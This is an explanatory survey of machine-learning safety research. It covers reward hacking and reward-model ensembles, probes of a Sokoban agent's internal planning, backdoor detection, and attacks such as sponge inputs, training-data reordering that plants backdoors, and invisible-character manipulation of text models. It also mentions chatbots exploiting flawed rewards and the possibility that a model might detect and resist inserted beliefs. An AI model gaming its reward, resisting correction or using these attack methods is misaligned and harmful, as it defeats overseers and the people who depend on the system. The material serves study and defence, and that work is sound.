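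Whether a proxy is hackable under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition can depend on the choice of base policy. Suppose our cleaning robot starts by flipping a coin for each room. Its true return averages 2.5, and the correlation between the proxy and the true reward is about 0.90. Any policy that always cleans the large room has a true return of at least 3, so the proxy is not hackable. Now suppose the robot starts by always cleaning the small rooms and flipping a coin only for the large one. The correlation is 1 and the true return averages 3.5. A robot that cleans only the large room maximizes the proxy but has a true return of 3, so the same proxy is now hackable.

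Laidlaw and colleagues' definition is better for deciding whether a deployed system has gone wrong, since it ignores harmless reversals and compares the system with a real alternative. The 2022 definition is better when nobody has a trustworthy base policy, or for judging whether further training could do harm. For example, a chatbot's true score might rise from its base policy's 60 to 80 and then fall to 65, losing most of the improvement. Under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition, this is not hacking because the chatbot still scores above its base policy, but under the 2022 definition the fall from 80 to 65 is hacking.

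The base policy also leads to a remedy. Let $r$ be the correlation between the proxy and the true reward under the base policy. Let $g_{\rm true}$ and $g_{\rm proxy}$ be the new policy's gains over the base policy in true and proxy return, each in standard deviations of that reward under the base policy. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

$$g_{\rm true} \ge \frac{g_{\rm proxy} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}}{r}$$

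Here $\chi^2$ measures how differently the two policies divide their time among situations and actions. Suppose $r = 0.9$ and training has raised the proxy return by one standard deviation. If $\chi^2$ is 2, the true return has risen by at least 0.43 standard deviations. If $\chi^2$ is 6, the bound is below zero, so the theorem does not guarantee any improvement. The theorem does not cover policies that do things the base policy never does, such as the robot that abandons the small rooms.

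Chatbot developers already penalize departures from a base policy, usually with the *KL divergence*, which compares the probabilities two policies assign to each action. But small differences in actions can add up. In a simulation of diabetes treatment where the proxy emphasized the cost of insulin, giving slightly less insulin each time led to very different blood glucose levels. Laidlaw and colleagues instead penalize differences in the states the policies reach. The table gives true returns, where higher is better.

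| Training | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic policy | Blood glucose (thousands) | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base policy) | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 |
| Proxy, KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 |
| Proxy, $\chi^2$ penalty | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 16.94 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | not run |

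The advantage is large for glucose but slight for the chatbot, where the KL results varied between runs by more than the advantage itself. These figures use the strength of each penalty that gave the highest true reward. A developer who cannot measure the true reward would have to choose the strength some other way.

### Learning the reward from people

For a chatbot, the proxy is usually a neural network. Nobody can write a formula for a good answer to a patient's question, so developers show people pairs of answers and ask which is better. They train a *reward model* to give each answer a score $r$, on the assumption that the probability of a person preferring answer $A$ to answer $B$ is

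$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(A)-r(B))}}$$

If $A$ scores 2 and $B$ scores 1, the model predicts that 73% of people will prefer $A$. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The chatbot then learns to produce answers that score highly, a process called *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF).

Answers usually improve at first and then get worse while the reward model's scores keep rising, which researchers call *overoptimization*. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), by Thomas Coste, Usman Anwar and Krueger at Cambridge and Robert Kirk at University College London, tested whether using several reward models instead of one would reduce it. The paper appeared at the ICLR conference in 2024.

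They trained five reward models on the same data, differing only in their random starting weights for the final layer and in the order of the examples. They then compared three ways of combining the scores $R_1, \dots, R_k$ for an answer. *Mean optimization* uses the average. *Worst-case optimization* uses the lowest score. *Uncertainty-weighted optimization* subtracts a penalty for disagreement:

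$$R_{\rm UWO} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_i R_i - \lambda\,\frac{1}{k}\sum_i \Big(R_i - \frac{1}{k}\sum_j R_j\Big)^2$$

Suppose five models score one answer 8, 2, 2, 2 and 1, and all give another answer 2.5. The first answer has the higher average, 3 to 2.5, only because one model gave it an 8. The second ranks higher by lowest score, 2.5 to 1, and also under the uncertainty penalty with $\lambda = 0.5$, which reduces the first answer's score to −0.2.

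Measuring overoptimization with human raters would have been expensive, so Coste and colleagues used a method from Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton. A "gold" reward model with 7 billion weights labelled pairs of answers in place of people, and much smaller reward models learned from those labels. In some experiments the researchers flipped 25% of the labels, since human raters often disagree at about that rate.

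One of their two optimization methods, *best-of-n sampling*, generates many answers and keeps the one with the highest score. With up to 12,500 answers per question and reward models of 44 million weights, the ensembles improved the final gold score by about 30% over the average single model, and by about 75% with flipped labels. Neither cautious rule led to overoptimization, but averaging the models' scores did when labels were noisy.

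The other method was PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that changes the chatbot itself. With PPO, the cautious rules reduced overoptimization but didn't eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 prevented the rest without notably reducing performance. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which significantly reduced performance. With noisy labels, disagreement among the models grew about 2.5 times during training on their average score, but only about 20% with the uncertainty penalty, so the penalty apparently worked as intended. Four models worked about as well as five.

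### Errors that all the models share

An ensemble of reward models helps only if its members make different mistakes. Flipping labels at random adds noise, but real raters also have consistent habits, such as preferring an answer that looks thorough. Every model trained on their choices can learn the same habit.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues tested this at Google with human preference data in *Helping or Herding?* (2023). They trained language models from scratch five times with different random seeds, then turned each into five reward models. This let them compare ensembles whose members shared their initial training with ensembles whose members did not. When the largest reward models picked the best of many summaries, the choices beat the original system's summaries 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with an ensemble that shared its initial training and 90% with one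 that did not. Coste and colleagues had used only ensembles with shared initial training, which take much less computation to train.

Even the more varied ensembles had obvious failures. About 8% of the answers in the preference data for a helpful assistant were lists, but after reinforcement learning against an ensemble, about half of the assistant's answers were lists. Summaries doubled in length and copied more of the original text. When the reward was for factual accuracy, summaries instead became shorter and left out numbers, since a vague summary contains less that could be wrong. The individual reward models all rewarded the same habits, so their agreement was not evidence that the answers were good.

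Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles estimate uncertainty well where preferences are finely balanced, but underestimate it far from the training data. Models in an ensemble are known to agree too readily on inputs unlike their training data, and optimization makes this problem worse by moving the chatbot towards such answers.

The Google researchers' conclusions are more negative than Coste and colleagues', but the results are compatible. Both groups found that ensembles beat single models. They disagree about whether ensembles nearly solve reward hacking, and the Google experiments are better evidence on that question because the researchers used human preferences and examined the answers themselves.

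### The remedy in 2025 and 2026

Ensembles are still the main way to estimate a reward model's uncertainty, according to *RewardUQ* (2026). Researchers have reduced the computation ensembles need and explained why they work, but have not removed the errors that ensemble members share.

Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, prove that if the reward models' errors average out to zero, training on an ensemble of $n$ models approaches the result of training on the true reward, with a gap that shrinks like $1/\sqrt{n}$. Any bias that the models share remains. Simple statistics shows how much this matters. If each model's error has variance $\sigma^2$ and any two errors have correlation $\rho$, the variance of the average error is

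$$\rho\,\sigma^2 + \frac{(1-\rho)\,\sigma^2}{n}$$

With a correlation of 0.5, five models reduce the variance by 40%, and adding more can never reduce it by more than half. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) also stresses that different seeds, or even different models, do not guarantee different errors. It cites a 2022 experiment in which Adam Gleave and Geoffrey Irving found that disagreement among reward models was only weakly related to their errors.

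The work by Monteiro Paes and colleagues also shows why small errors can have large effects. The best policy under a KL penalty of weight $\lambda$ multiplies the original probability of each answer by a factor proportional to $e^{r/\lambda}$, where $r$ is the answer's reward. If the reward model overrates an answer by 2 points, that answer becomes about 7 times too likely relative to the others when $\lambda = 1$, and about 22,000 times too likely when $\lambda = 0.2$. With a weak penalty, even a modest shared bias can therefore strongly affect which answers the policy gives.

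The rules for combining scores turn out to be closely related. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three from

$$\tilde r = -\beta \log E\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big]$$

where the average is over the plausible rewards for an answer. A very large $\beta$ gives the mean and a very small one gives the lowest score. Keeping only the first two terms of an expansion gives the mean minus the variance divided by $2\beta$, which is the uncertainty penalty. For the scores 8, 2, 2, 2 and 1 with $\beta = 1$, the full formula gives about 1.87, while the uncertainty penalty gave −0.2, lower than any of the five models. The short version can therefore be far too harsh when one model is an outlier. But if all five models overrate an answer equally, every version of the formula overrates it too.

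*Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reduced the computation an ensemble needs by using one network with three separate output layers, and this still reduced overoptimization compared with a single reward model. Because the three outputs share nearly all their weights, Eisenstein and colleagues' results suggest that they would also share many errors.

Cautious training can also increase reward hacking. Developers sometimes train a model on a fixed collection of answers, with a penalty that keeps it close to its starting point, before they let it learn from its own attempts. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) found that a stronger penalty in the first stage can lead to more reward hacking in the second, when the hacking comes from answers unlike the reward model's training data. A cautious first stage therefore does not remove the need for a better reward in the second.

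A more direct way to address shared errors is to collect new judgements where the policy has started to exploit the reward. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, start with a reward that a person has written and train a policy on it. Someone then compares that policy's behaviour with a reference policy's, and a neural network learns a correction to add to the reward. The training favours lowering the score of the rejected behaviour and leaves the reward mostly unchanged where it already agreed with the comparisons. The process then repeats with the corrected reward.

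In the ankles-first case, a doctor comparing a day under the scheduler with an ordinary day would prefer the ordinary one, and the correction would learn to penalize making the stroke patient wait. On a set of reward-hacking tests, the method matched or beat the alternatives and needed far fewer comparisons than learning a reward from scratch. In those tests, however, a formula based on the true reward supplied the preferences. A real doctor would have to notice that the stroke patient had waited too long, even though the waiting-time figures looked excellent.

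## Interpretability and what training leaves in a network

The doctor can correct the scheduler's reward only after noticing a bad outcome. *Interpretability* researchers try to find such problems earlier by explaining a network's behaviour from its internal workings. Krueger's students and their collaborators used interpretability to study whether an agent plans ahead and what a language model retains about its training.

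### Probes and interventions

When a network processes an input, each of its units outputs a number, called its *activation*. A *concept* is a feature that people can name and that sorts inputs into classes, such as whether a patient came by ambulance. To find out whether a network represents a concept, researchers train a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that predicts the class from the activations. For each class $k$ the probe learns a list of weights $w_k$ and computes a score

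$$l_k = w_k \cdot g$$

where $g$ is the list of activations. The class with the highest score is the prediction. If the probe does well on new inputs, the activations contain a linear representation of the concept.

The network may still make no use of the information a probe finds in it. Suppose two units in the triage network become active for ambulance arrivals, but only one of them affects a patient's priority. A probe could rely entirely on the other unit and be right every time. A probe can also compute the answer from raw information that the network has passed along, so researchers compare it with a probe trained on the raw input.

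A *causal intervention* directly tests whether a network uses its representation of a concept. Researchers change the activations that seem to represent the concept, leave the input alone, and check whether the behaviour changes as expected. For example, they could replace the activations for a walk-in patient with those for an ambulance arrival and see whether the patient moves up the queue. Mini and colleagues did something similar when they swapped the maze network's cheese channels.

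### An agent that pushes boxes

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Bush, Chung and colleagues used both methods on an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on an 8-by-8 grid with walls. The player can't pull a box, so one careless push can make a level impossible to solve.

Engineers usually build planning into a game-playing program by giving it an explicit model of what each move leads to. This agent is *model-free*, meaning it has no such model and training only adjusts its weights to earn more reward. Its design, DRC, dates from 2019. The agent's memory has three layers, each with 32 numbers for every square of the board, and the network updates it in three *ticks* before each move. After 250 million moves of training, the agent solved 97.3% of new levels. It did better on harder levels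 when the researchers made it wait before its first move. This looks like planning, but learned rules of thumb might produce the same behaviour.

Bush and colleagues count an agent as planning if it forms possible sequences of future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts under their influence. They guessed that this agent would store its plans square by square, using two concepts. *Box push direction* is the direction in which a box will next leave a square. *Agent approach direction* is the direction of the agent's next move onto a square. Each concept has five classes: up, down, left, right and never.

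The correct labels depend on what the agent does later, so the researchers recorded 3,000 complete games and labelled the squares afterwards. Each probe read only the 32 numbers for one square in one layer, so it had 160 weights, too few to compute much by itself. These probes did far better than probes that read the raw board. Adding the eight neighbouring squares barely helped, so the network apparently stores its prediction for a square at that square's own position in memory.

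They also tested whether the agent stores a list of moves, such as left, left, up. Probes with 10,240 weights, which read a whole layer at once, predicted the agent's action up to ten moves ahead only slightly better than probes on the raw board. The plan therefore seems to be more like a map marked with arrows than a list of moves.

The researchers then read this map after each tick. Routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, several at a time. In one level, the first route took a box down a corridor where it would have blocked the agent's way. Over the next few ticks, a longer route that worked replaced it. When the agent had to wait for five moves, the map predicted its later actions steadily better over the 15 extra ticks.

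### Steering the agent

A probe's weights also provide a way to intervene. Adding $w_k$ to the activations at a square pushes the network towards representing class $k$ there:

$$g' = g + w_k$$

Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route, which the agent normally took, and a long one. They added the vector for "never" along the short route and a direction vector at the start of the long one. They counted the intervention as a success if the agent solved the level by the long route. The table gives success rates over 200 levels of each type, with random vectors of similar size for comparison.

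| Layer | Agent's path, probe vectors | Agent's path, random vectors | Box's route, probe vectors | Box's route, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random vectors often diverted the agent too, and their effect varied widely between sets, so the success rates overstate how much the concepts contributed. The margin over random vectors was smallest for boxes in layer 1. Interventions on the agent's path worked much less well without the "never" vectors, so ruling squares out accounted for much of their effect.

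The result of another experiment is harder to explain as disruption to the network. Each level has one box beside a target at the mouth of a corridor, and another box and target at the far end. Pushing the first box onto its target straight away earns a reward but blocks the corridor. The agent solved none of 200 such levels without extra time to think, and the vast majority with it. Adding the right vectors enabled it to solve levels without the extra time. Disruption might make an agent take a detour, but it would be unlikely to make it solve puzzles it otherwise fails.

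Calling this planning would have been harder to justify if the raw board had predicted the agent's future moves just as well, if the interventions had failed, or if extra ticks had left the map unchanged. It would also have been harder to justify if the representations had appeared at a different stage of training from the benefit of waiting, but the two emerged together. The evidence is weakest for evaluation, because it consists mainly of selected examples from handcrafted levels. A process that extended routes and dropped the ones that hit obstacles might look the same from outside.

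### Inside the planner

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025), Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues at FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation in Berkeley, examined that process in another network of the same design. The network has 96 *channels*, each holding one number for every square, and they found that 59 of these hold the plan. Particular weights copy a planned move to the square where it would lead. Walls produce negative values, which spread back along a route and erase it. The network therefore contains parts of a model of what moves lead to, although nobody built one in. This adds to the case for evaluation that the examples made.

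Erasing the memory in the 59 plan channels at each step reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while erasing the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%. Erasing a random 37 of the plan channels still reduced it by 41.3%, so the number of channels erased does not fully explain the difference.

Taufeeque and colleagues also argue that probes find a predictive representation, not a causal one. They measured how often an intervention made the agent take a chosen alternative move. For boxes, changing the channels directly worked 86.3% of the time, compared with 82.5% for a probe. For the agent's own movements, direct changes worked 53.2% of the time and the probe 20.7%. The criticism is too sweeping for boxes, where the probe did nearly as well. But the probes also gave weight to channels that only correlated with the plan, which is the problem with the two ambulance units.

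Taufeeque and colleagues call the network a *mesa-optimizer*, a trained system that pursues a goal by its own internal reasoning. Its goal differs slightly from the training reward. The reward includes a small penalty for every step, but the values in the plan channels do not measure route length. The agent usually takes short routes because they connect box to target first. The researchers used this to make it take the longer of two routes. The mismatch is harmless here, but a larger one could lead to goal misgeneralization.

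Both studies show that reward alone can produce an internal search, so a larger system without a built-in planner may still plan. They provide much less insight into how a language model would plan. The researchers knew where to look in DRC's memory because it has the same layout as the board, but a language model's activations have no such layout. Bush and colleagues found some evidence of planning in a different type of network and in a simplified Pac-Man game, but they leave open whether a general-purpose agent can learn to plan in any environment.

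Language models write out reasoning that people can read without a probe, and members of the group, including Anwar, also study whether that text is reliable.

### Learning which sources to believe

A language model's training text contains both reliable and unreliable sources. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2023) tests whether a model learns more from the reliable ones. The experiments used a 2.8-billion-weight version of Pythia, an openly available language model.

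The data for the first stage of training contained "definitions", each consisting of a random tag, an alias such as "xyz" and the name of a famous person, along with questions and answers about the aliases. The answers were true of the person named when the definition carried one tag, and false when it carried the other. For example, if the first tag introduced xyz as Cleopatra, the answer to what xyz did was "Queen". The model could therefore use the first tag as a sign of reliability.

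In the second stage, the model was trained on definitions of new aliases with the same two tags, but not on questions about those aliases. Nothing in this stage rewarded treating the tags differently, yet the model later answered questions about the new aliases more accurately when their definitions had carried the reliable tag. The difference was small but statistically significant over 20 runs. The researchers call this *implicit meta-learning* because the first stage changed how the model learned in the second, though the training wasn't designed to do that.

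A source's record could outweigh the truth of its claims. When the tags were right 95% of the time in the first stage, the model took up false definitions with the reliable tag more than true ones with the unreliable tag. Someone who took control of a source with a good record might therefore plant false beliefs in a model quite easily.

It is less clear that the model was giving the reliable source extra credit. When the researchers asked the model directly who an alias referred to, it did better on definitions with a completely new tag than on those with the reliable one. They could not explain this.

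They did find a clue to how the effect arises. Training on an example moves the weights in a direction determined by the example's *gradient*. Before the second stage, the gradients for reliable-looking definitions were already more similar to the gradients for the matching questions, so learning one of these definitions should also improve the answers. The effect weakened with larger batches of examples per training step, as this explanation predicts, but the model's overall performance also fell.

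When the model answered a question about an alias, linear probes could not identify which tag had accompanied the alias's definition. The model was therefore probably not retrieving the tag and using it to determine whether to treat the definition as true. This evidence is limited, because the information could be present in a form that linear probes miss. The probes succeeded when the alias came before the tag in the definitions, but this did not show that the model used the tag.

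The effect became noticeable in Pythia models with a billion weights and grew with size. This suggests that it could occur in today's much larger models, but larger models have also learned more of the facts that the test depends on. All the data was artificial, whereas real sources are right about some subjects and wrong about others, and their statements don't all carry a tag.

### Reading the order of training

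In *Fresh in memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) found that a language model's activations also reflect when it learned something. They trained Llama-3.2-1B, a model with about a billion weights, on six sets of facts about different people, one set after another. They again replaced the names with random aliases, so that the model's earlier knowledge could not indicate the order.

They then asked the model about each alias and averaged the activations for each set. In a suitable two-dimensional view, the six averages lay roughly on a straight line, in the order the model had been trained on the sets. A linear probe could distinguish people in the first set from people in the last with over 90% accuracy, including people it had not been trained on. It was less accurate at distinguishing neighbouring sets, especially early ones.

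The line mostly tracks how recently the model saw a set. When the researchers trained the model on an old set again, that set's average moved to the recent end. Training three times as long on a set also moved its average in that direction, so position on the line does not depend on recency alone. The order remained after 30 further passes through all six sets mixed together. By then the probe's accuracy had fallen to about 63%, compared with 50% for guessing.

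The researchers tested whether the probes were only detecting larger activations or more confident answers for recent facts. They selected examples from early and late training that matched on six statistics of the activations, such as their overall size, and trained new probes on them. At eight of the ten text positions tested, these probes did about as well as probes trained on a random selection of the same size. Matching on measures of the model's confidence gave a similar result. What the probes detect is therefore still unknown.

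The researchers also took a model trained in two stages and trained it further to name the stage in which an alias had appeared. It was right for 79.8% of aliases left out of this extra training. This is stronger evidence than a probe, because the network's own computation produced the answer. But the researchers did not show that models use this information without being trained to.

The distinction matters when developers try to change a model's beliefs, which they can do by training it on invented documents. Krasheninnikov and colleagues raise the possibility, for future research, that a model able to tell that it acquired several beliefs together and recently might identify them as insertions and resist them. They also found the order in a model with 8 billion weights, where a probe reached about 85% accuracy, but they have not shown that a model trained in the ordinary way would notice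 an inserted belief.

### The same training, different methods

Language models can also learn from examples in a prompt, without any change to their weights. Anwar, von Oswald and colleagues (2024) used attacks to study how they do this in *Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens*. They trained a *transformer*, the type of network behind most language models, on number problems instead of text. Each prompt gave 40 pairs $(x_i, y_i)$ that followed a hidden linear rule, $y = w \cdot x$, and the network had to predict $y$ for a new $x$. The attacker changed some of the pairs to make the network predict a number they chose.

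For a simplified transformer with one layer, they proved that changing a single pair is enough. Earlier research had shown that this network in effect takes one step of training on the examples. Leaving out some scaling, its prediction is

$$\hat y = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} y_i\,(x_i \cdot x_{\rm new})$$

where $M$ is the number of pairs. Suppose the rule is $y = 2x$ and the pairs are (1, 2), (−1, −2), (1, 2) and (−1, −2). For a new $x$ of 1, the prediction is 2, which is correct. If the attacker changes the last $y$ from −2 to −394, the prediction becomes 100. The network has no way to recognise an outlier and ignore it.

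More standard transformers were also vulnerable. Changing the $x$ in one pair brought the prediction close to the number the attacker wanted, though an attacker who could change only the $y$ values usually needed to change several pairs. Models trained on prompts with three attacked pairs could also resist attacks on seven. Adding this training at the end worked about as well as using it from the start.

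The researchers also used the attacks to compare networks that answered ordinary prompts equally well. If two networks use the same method, an attack designed for one should also work on the other. Attacks carried over well between networks with three or six layers that had started from different random weights, but poorly between larger ones. Attacks designed for the one-layer network disrupted the standard networks without producing the chosen number. Attacks also carried over poorly between transformers and ordinary least squares, the textbook way to fit a line. These results count against earlier claims that transformers learn the one-layer network's method or ordinary least squares.

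Anwar and colleagues note that this evidence is indirect, since the larger networks could use one method with different settings. Other results give more reason to think that an explanation of one model can apply to another. Taufeeque and colleagues found the same planning mechanisms in four more Sokoban networks with different random starts. The training-order line also pointed in roughly the same direction in separate runs, though all those runs started from the same trained model. An explanation may therefore apply better across versions of one language model than across models trained separately, but none of these experiments tested that in a large model.

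### Looking for backdoors in the weights

A *backdoor* is a hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in a network and can set off with a particular input, called the *trigger*. A backdoored triage model might work normally but mark a patient urgent whenever the nurse's note contains a certain odd phrase. Ordinary tests would almost certainly miss this because they would not include the phrase.

In *Detecting Backdoors with Meta-Models* (2023), Langosco, Alex and colleagues tried to find backdoors without running the suspect network. They trained a *meta-model*, a network whose input is another network's weights, on about 4,000 small image classifiers, some clean and some backdoored. It detected backdoors with over 99% accuracy when the triggers were of the same kind as in its training, but had only "some success" with other kinds. The second result matters more in practice because an attacker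 can choose an unfamiliar trigger.

Even a backdoor detector with 99% accuracy could be too inaccurate for routine screening. Suppose one network in 1,000 has a backdoor and the detector is right 99% of the time about both clean and backdoored networks. In a batch of 1,000, it would probably find the backdoored one but also flag about ten clean ones.

The meta-model needs thousands of networks with known answers, which is practical for small image classifiers but not for large language models. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme, describes weight analysis as powerful but notes that the signs of a backdoor vary with the task and the network's design. A detector trained on one type of network may therefore be unreliable on another.

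*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent method that searches language models for the trigger itself. Backdoored models tend to memorise the examples that planted the backdoor, so the scanner gets the model to reproduce some of this text, then looks for phrases that cause unusual patterns in the model's outputs and internal activity.

It is still easier to detect that a language model has a backdoor than to find the backdoor itself. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* tested a range of methods on language models, including one with a backdoor designed to avoid detection. Some methods could flag a tampered model, but none reliably found the backdoor. The search was more likely to find jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past a model's safeguards without any planted trigger. A hospital might therefore learn that its model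 was suspect without learning which phrase triggers the backdoor.

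## Security of machine learning systems: the Computer Laboratory's attacks

Scanning the triage model's weights for a backdoor would leave most of the hospital's software unchecked. The model also depends on code that splits notes into pieces, a source of random numbers, data stored on someone else's disks and chips in a cloud company's data centre. Ross Anderson and his colleagues in the Computer Laboratory's Security Group looked for ways to attack a model through these parts. Systems that contain neural networks "are still computer systems", according to a post on the group's blog, Light Blue Touchpaper, and well-known kinds of attack still work on them.

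Engineers often judge a model by its average performance, but security engineers plan for the worst input anyone might send. They also consider who pays for an attack. Cloud companies could charge per query because they knew what an average query cost to run, so an attacker who made a query unusually expensive left the company to pay the extra cost. Security engineers check suppliers too, because one corrupted component can affect every product that contains it. In a talk summarised in Light Blue Touchpaper's *Category Archives*, Anderson argued that defences will usually have to work at the level of the whole system. By September 2023, Anderson's CV on the University of Cambridge website listed adversarial machine learning as the group's most recent technical topic.

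### What an attacker can damage

Security engineers traditionally divide attacks into three types by the damage they cause. An attack on *confidentiality* reveals something secret, such as a patient's record in the training data. An attack on *integrity* makes the system give wrong results, and an attack on *availability* stops people from getting results in time.

A threat model also has to state how much the attacker knows. A *white-box* attacker knows the model's design and weights, while a *black-box* attacker can only send inputs and observe the outputs. The less an attack requires, the more people could carry it out, so a modest result from a black-box attack can matter more than a dramatic one from a white-box attack.

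### Inputs that waste energy

In *Sponge Examples* (2020), Shumailov, Zhao and colleagues attacked the availability of neural networks. A sponge example is an input designed to maximise a network's energy use or response time. They considered white-box and black-box attackers, as well as a "blind" attacker who cannot even time the model's replies and has to reuse inputs made for another model.

Language models process text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. A familiar word is usually one token, but an unfamiliar one splits into several. With a common English vocabulary, "athazagoraphobia" becomes four tokens, or seven with a single typing error. A translation model also writes its output one token at a time, with another pass through the network for each, so the work grows roughly with the number of input tokens times the number of output tokens. For example, a short message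 with 5 tokens and a 6-token translation would take 30 units of work. A nonsense message of the same length might have 12 tokens and produce a 75-token translation, which would take 900.

In English-to-German translation, the white-box attack found 15-character inputs that used about 28 times as much energy as natural text on a GPU and took 24 times as long. The effect was only about fourfold for one English-to-French model and at most twofold for judging whether a sentence was grammatical. Blind attacks on other translation models multiplied energy use and time by 1.6 to 3.3. Even random text used 13.5 times as much energy as natural text in one comprehension task.

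The researchers also tried a black-box attack on Microsoft's commercial translator. Inputs of only 50 characters raised its response time from 1 millisecond to as much as 6 seconds, and some translations ran to thousands of characters. The researchers told Microsoft about the problem and worked with the company to add sponge examples to a public catalogue of attacks on AI.

Image models were much less vulnerable, because they usually resize every picture to the same dimensions. Some chips save energy by skipping multiplications by zero. An attacker can choose an image that produces fewer zeros, but this raised energy use by only 1–3%. *The Impact of Uniform Inputs on Activation Sparsity and Energy-Latency Attacks* (2024) later matched the effect of such attacks with simpler images that took far less computation to find.

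As a defence, Shumailov and colleagues suggest measuring the computing resources that natural inputs use and stopping any computation that uses far more. The threshold is a compromise, because a legitimate note full of rare drug names also splits into many tokens. An error message may be acceptable in a translation service, but a self-driving car needs a design that copes with the worst case, or a fallback such as slowing to a stop. In a set of slides, Anderson (2021) complained that engineers had known this for decades and that machine learning enthusiasts were ignoring it.

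An attacker with access to training can do more lasting damage. In *Energy-Latency Attacks via Sponge Poisoning*, Cinà, Demontis and colleagues (2022) altered a few of the updates to a model's weights so that the model used more energy on every input. This almost cancelled the energy savings from specialised chips, and repairing the model afterwards may be too expensive for most users.

### The order of the training data

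Developers normally show a model its training examples in random order, in small groups called *batches*, and adjust the model's weights after each batch. In *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2021) studied an attacker who controls only how the examples reach the model. In the black-box version, the attacker cannot see the model and has no prior knowledge of the data. The attack code could be in the storage system or the shuffling software.

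A model with one weight, $w$, shows why order matters. Suppose example A has the loss $\frac{1}{2}(w-1)^2$, which pulls $w$ towards 1, and example B has the loss $\frac{1}{2}(w+1)^2$, which pulls it towards −1. Start at $w = 0$ with a step size of 0.5. Training on A and then B moves the weight to 0.5 and then to −0.25. Training on B and then A leaves it at 0.25. For $N$ batches and a step size of $\eta$, the part of the result that depends on order is approximately

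$$\eta^2 \sum_{j=1}^{N}\sum_{k<j} \nabla^2 L_j\,\nabla L_k$$

where $\nabla L_k$ is the gradient of batch $k$'s loss at the starting weights, and $\nabla^2 L_j$ describes how batch $j$'s gradient changes as the weights move. With random shuffling, these effects are as likely to push one way as the other. An attacker can make them add up.

The black-box attacker watches one complete pass through the data, called an *epoch*, and trains a smaller stand-in model on it. The attacker then uses the stand-in's errors to decide how to arrange the examples. The table gives accuracy on test data for four such arrangements. Like CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 is a collection of photographs, and the third task is sorting news stories by topic.

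| Training order | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 90.5% | 75.6% | 90.9% |
| Same batches, different order | 78.2–79.7% | 51.5–54.0% | 90.4–91.8% |
| Examples regrouped into new batches | 26.1–31.0% | 18.0–31.4% | 56.5–89.2% |

Reordering whole batches had almost no effect on the news model. The image models did best in the first epoch, while the attacker was only observing, and regrouping then reduced their accuracy to around the level of guessing. A developer would notice that, but subtler damage is also possible. After one epoch of reordered batches early in training, accuracy was still 3 points lower 90 epochs later.

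The attacker can also plant a backdoor without doctoring any images, by choosing genuine images whose combined gradient resembles that of images with the trigger. With one trigger, the backdoor worked on up to 91% of test images for a white-box attacker and 68% for a black-box one, compared with over 99% when the researchers doctored the training images. Accuracy on ordinary images barely changed. A different trigger worked on only 34% and 18%, where guessing would give about 10%. These attacks do more than reorder the training data, because the attacker chooses which genuine images to use and can repeat or omit them.

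The group's blog gives the example of a company that wants a secretly sexist credit-scoring system. It could collect financial records that represent the whole population but start training on ten rich men and ten poor women. An auditor who inspected only the records would find nothing wrong. Shumailov and colleagues therefore want developers to be able to show where the randomness in their training came from. For example, an auditor could supply the random seed that sets the order of the training data and later check that the developer used it.

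### Text that looks the same to people

In his slides, Anderson traces the next attack to an accident with sponge examples, when a few Chinese characters in a Russian text stalled a translation. Computers store text as numbers, and different sequences of numbers can look identical on a screen. In *Bad Characters*, Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues (2021) used this to change what a model reads without changing what a person sees. They tried four kinds of change: invisible characters, look-alike letters from other alphabets, control codes that change the order in which text is displayed, and codes that delete a neighbouring character on the screen. In one example, a person reads an instruction to send money to account 1234, but the French translation names account 4321.

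The attacker can query the model without limit but cannot see its weights. Boucher and colleagues tested five open models and three commercial ones on translation, abuse detection and three other tasks. One change was often enough to reduce performance significantly, and three made most of the models useless. An abuse detector rated one insult 96.8% likely to be toxic before the changes and 8.2% likely afterwards. With five changes, attackers could often choose which wrong answer the model gave. They succeeded up to 80% of the time when a model had to judge whether one sentence followed from another. This fell only to 79.6% when they could see the model's answer but not its probabilities.

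Some combinations of attack and model failed. Invisible characters had no effect on several of the models, probably because those models discarded them or had been trained on text that contained them. This suggests that the simplest defence is to remove these characters before the text reaches the model. However, some text needs them, such as Persian, which uses one in its spelling.

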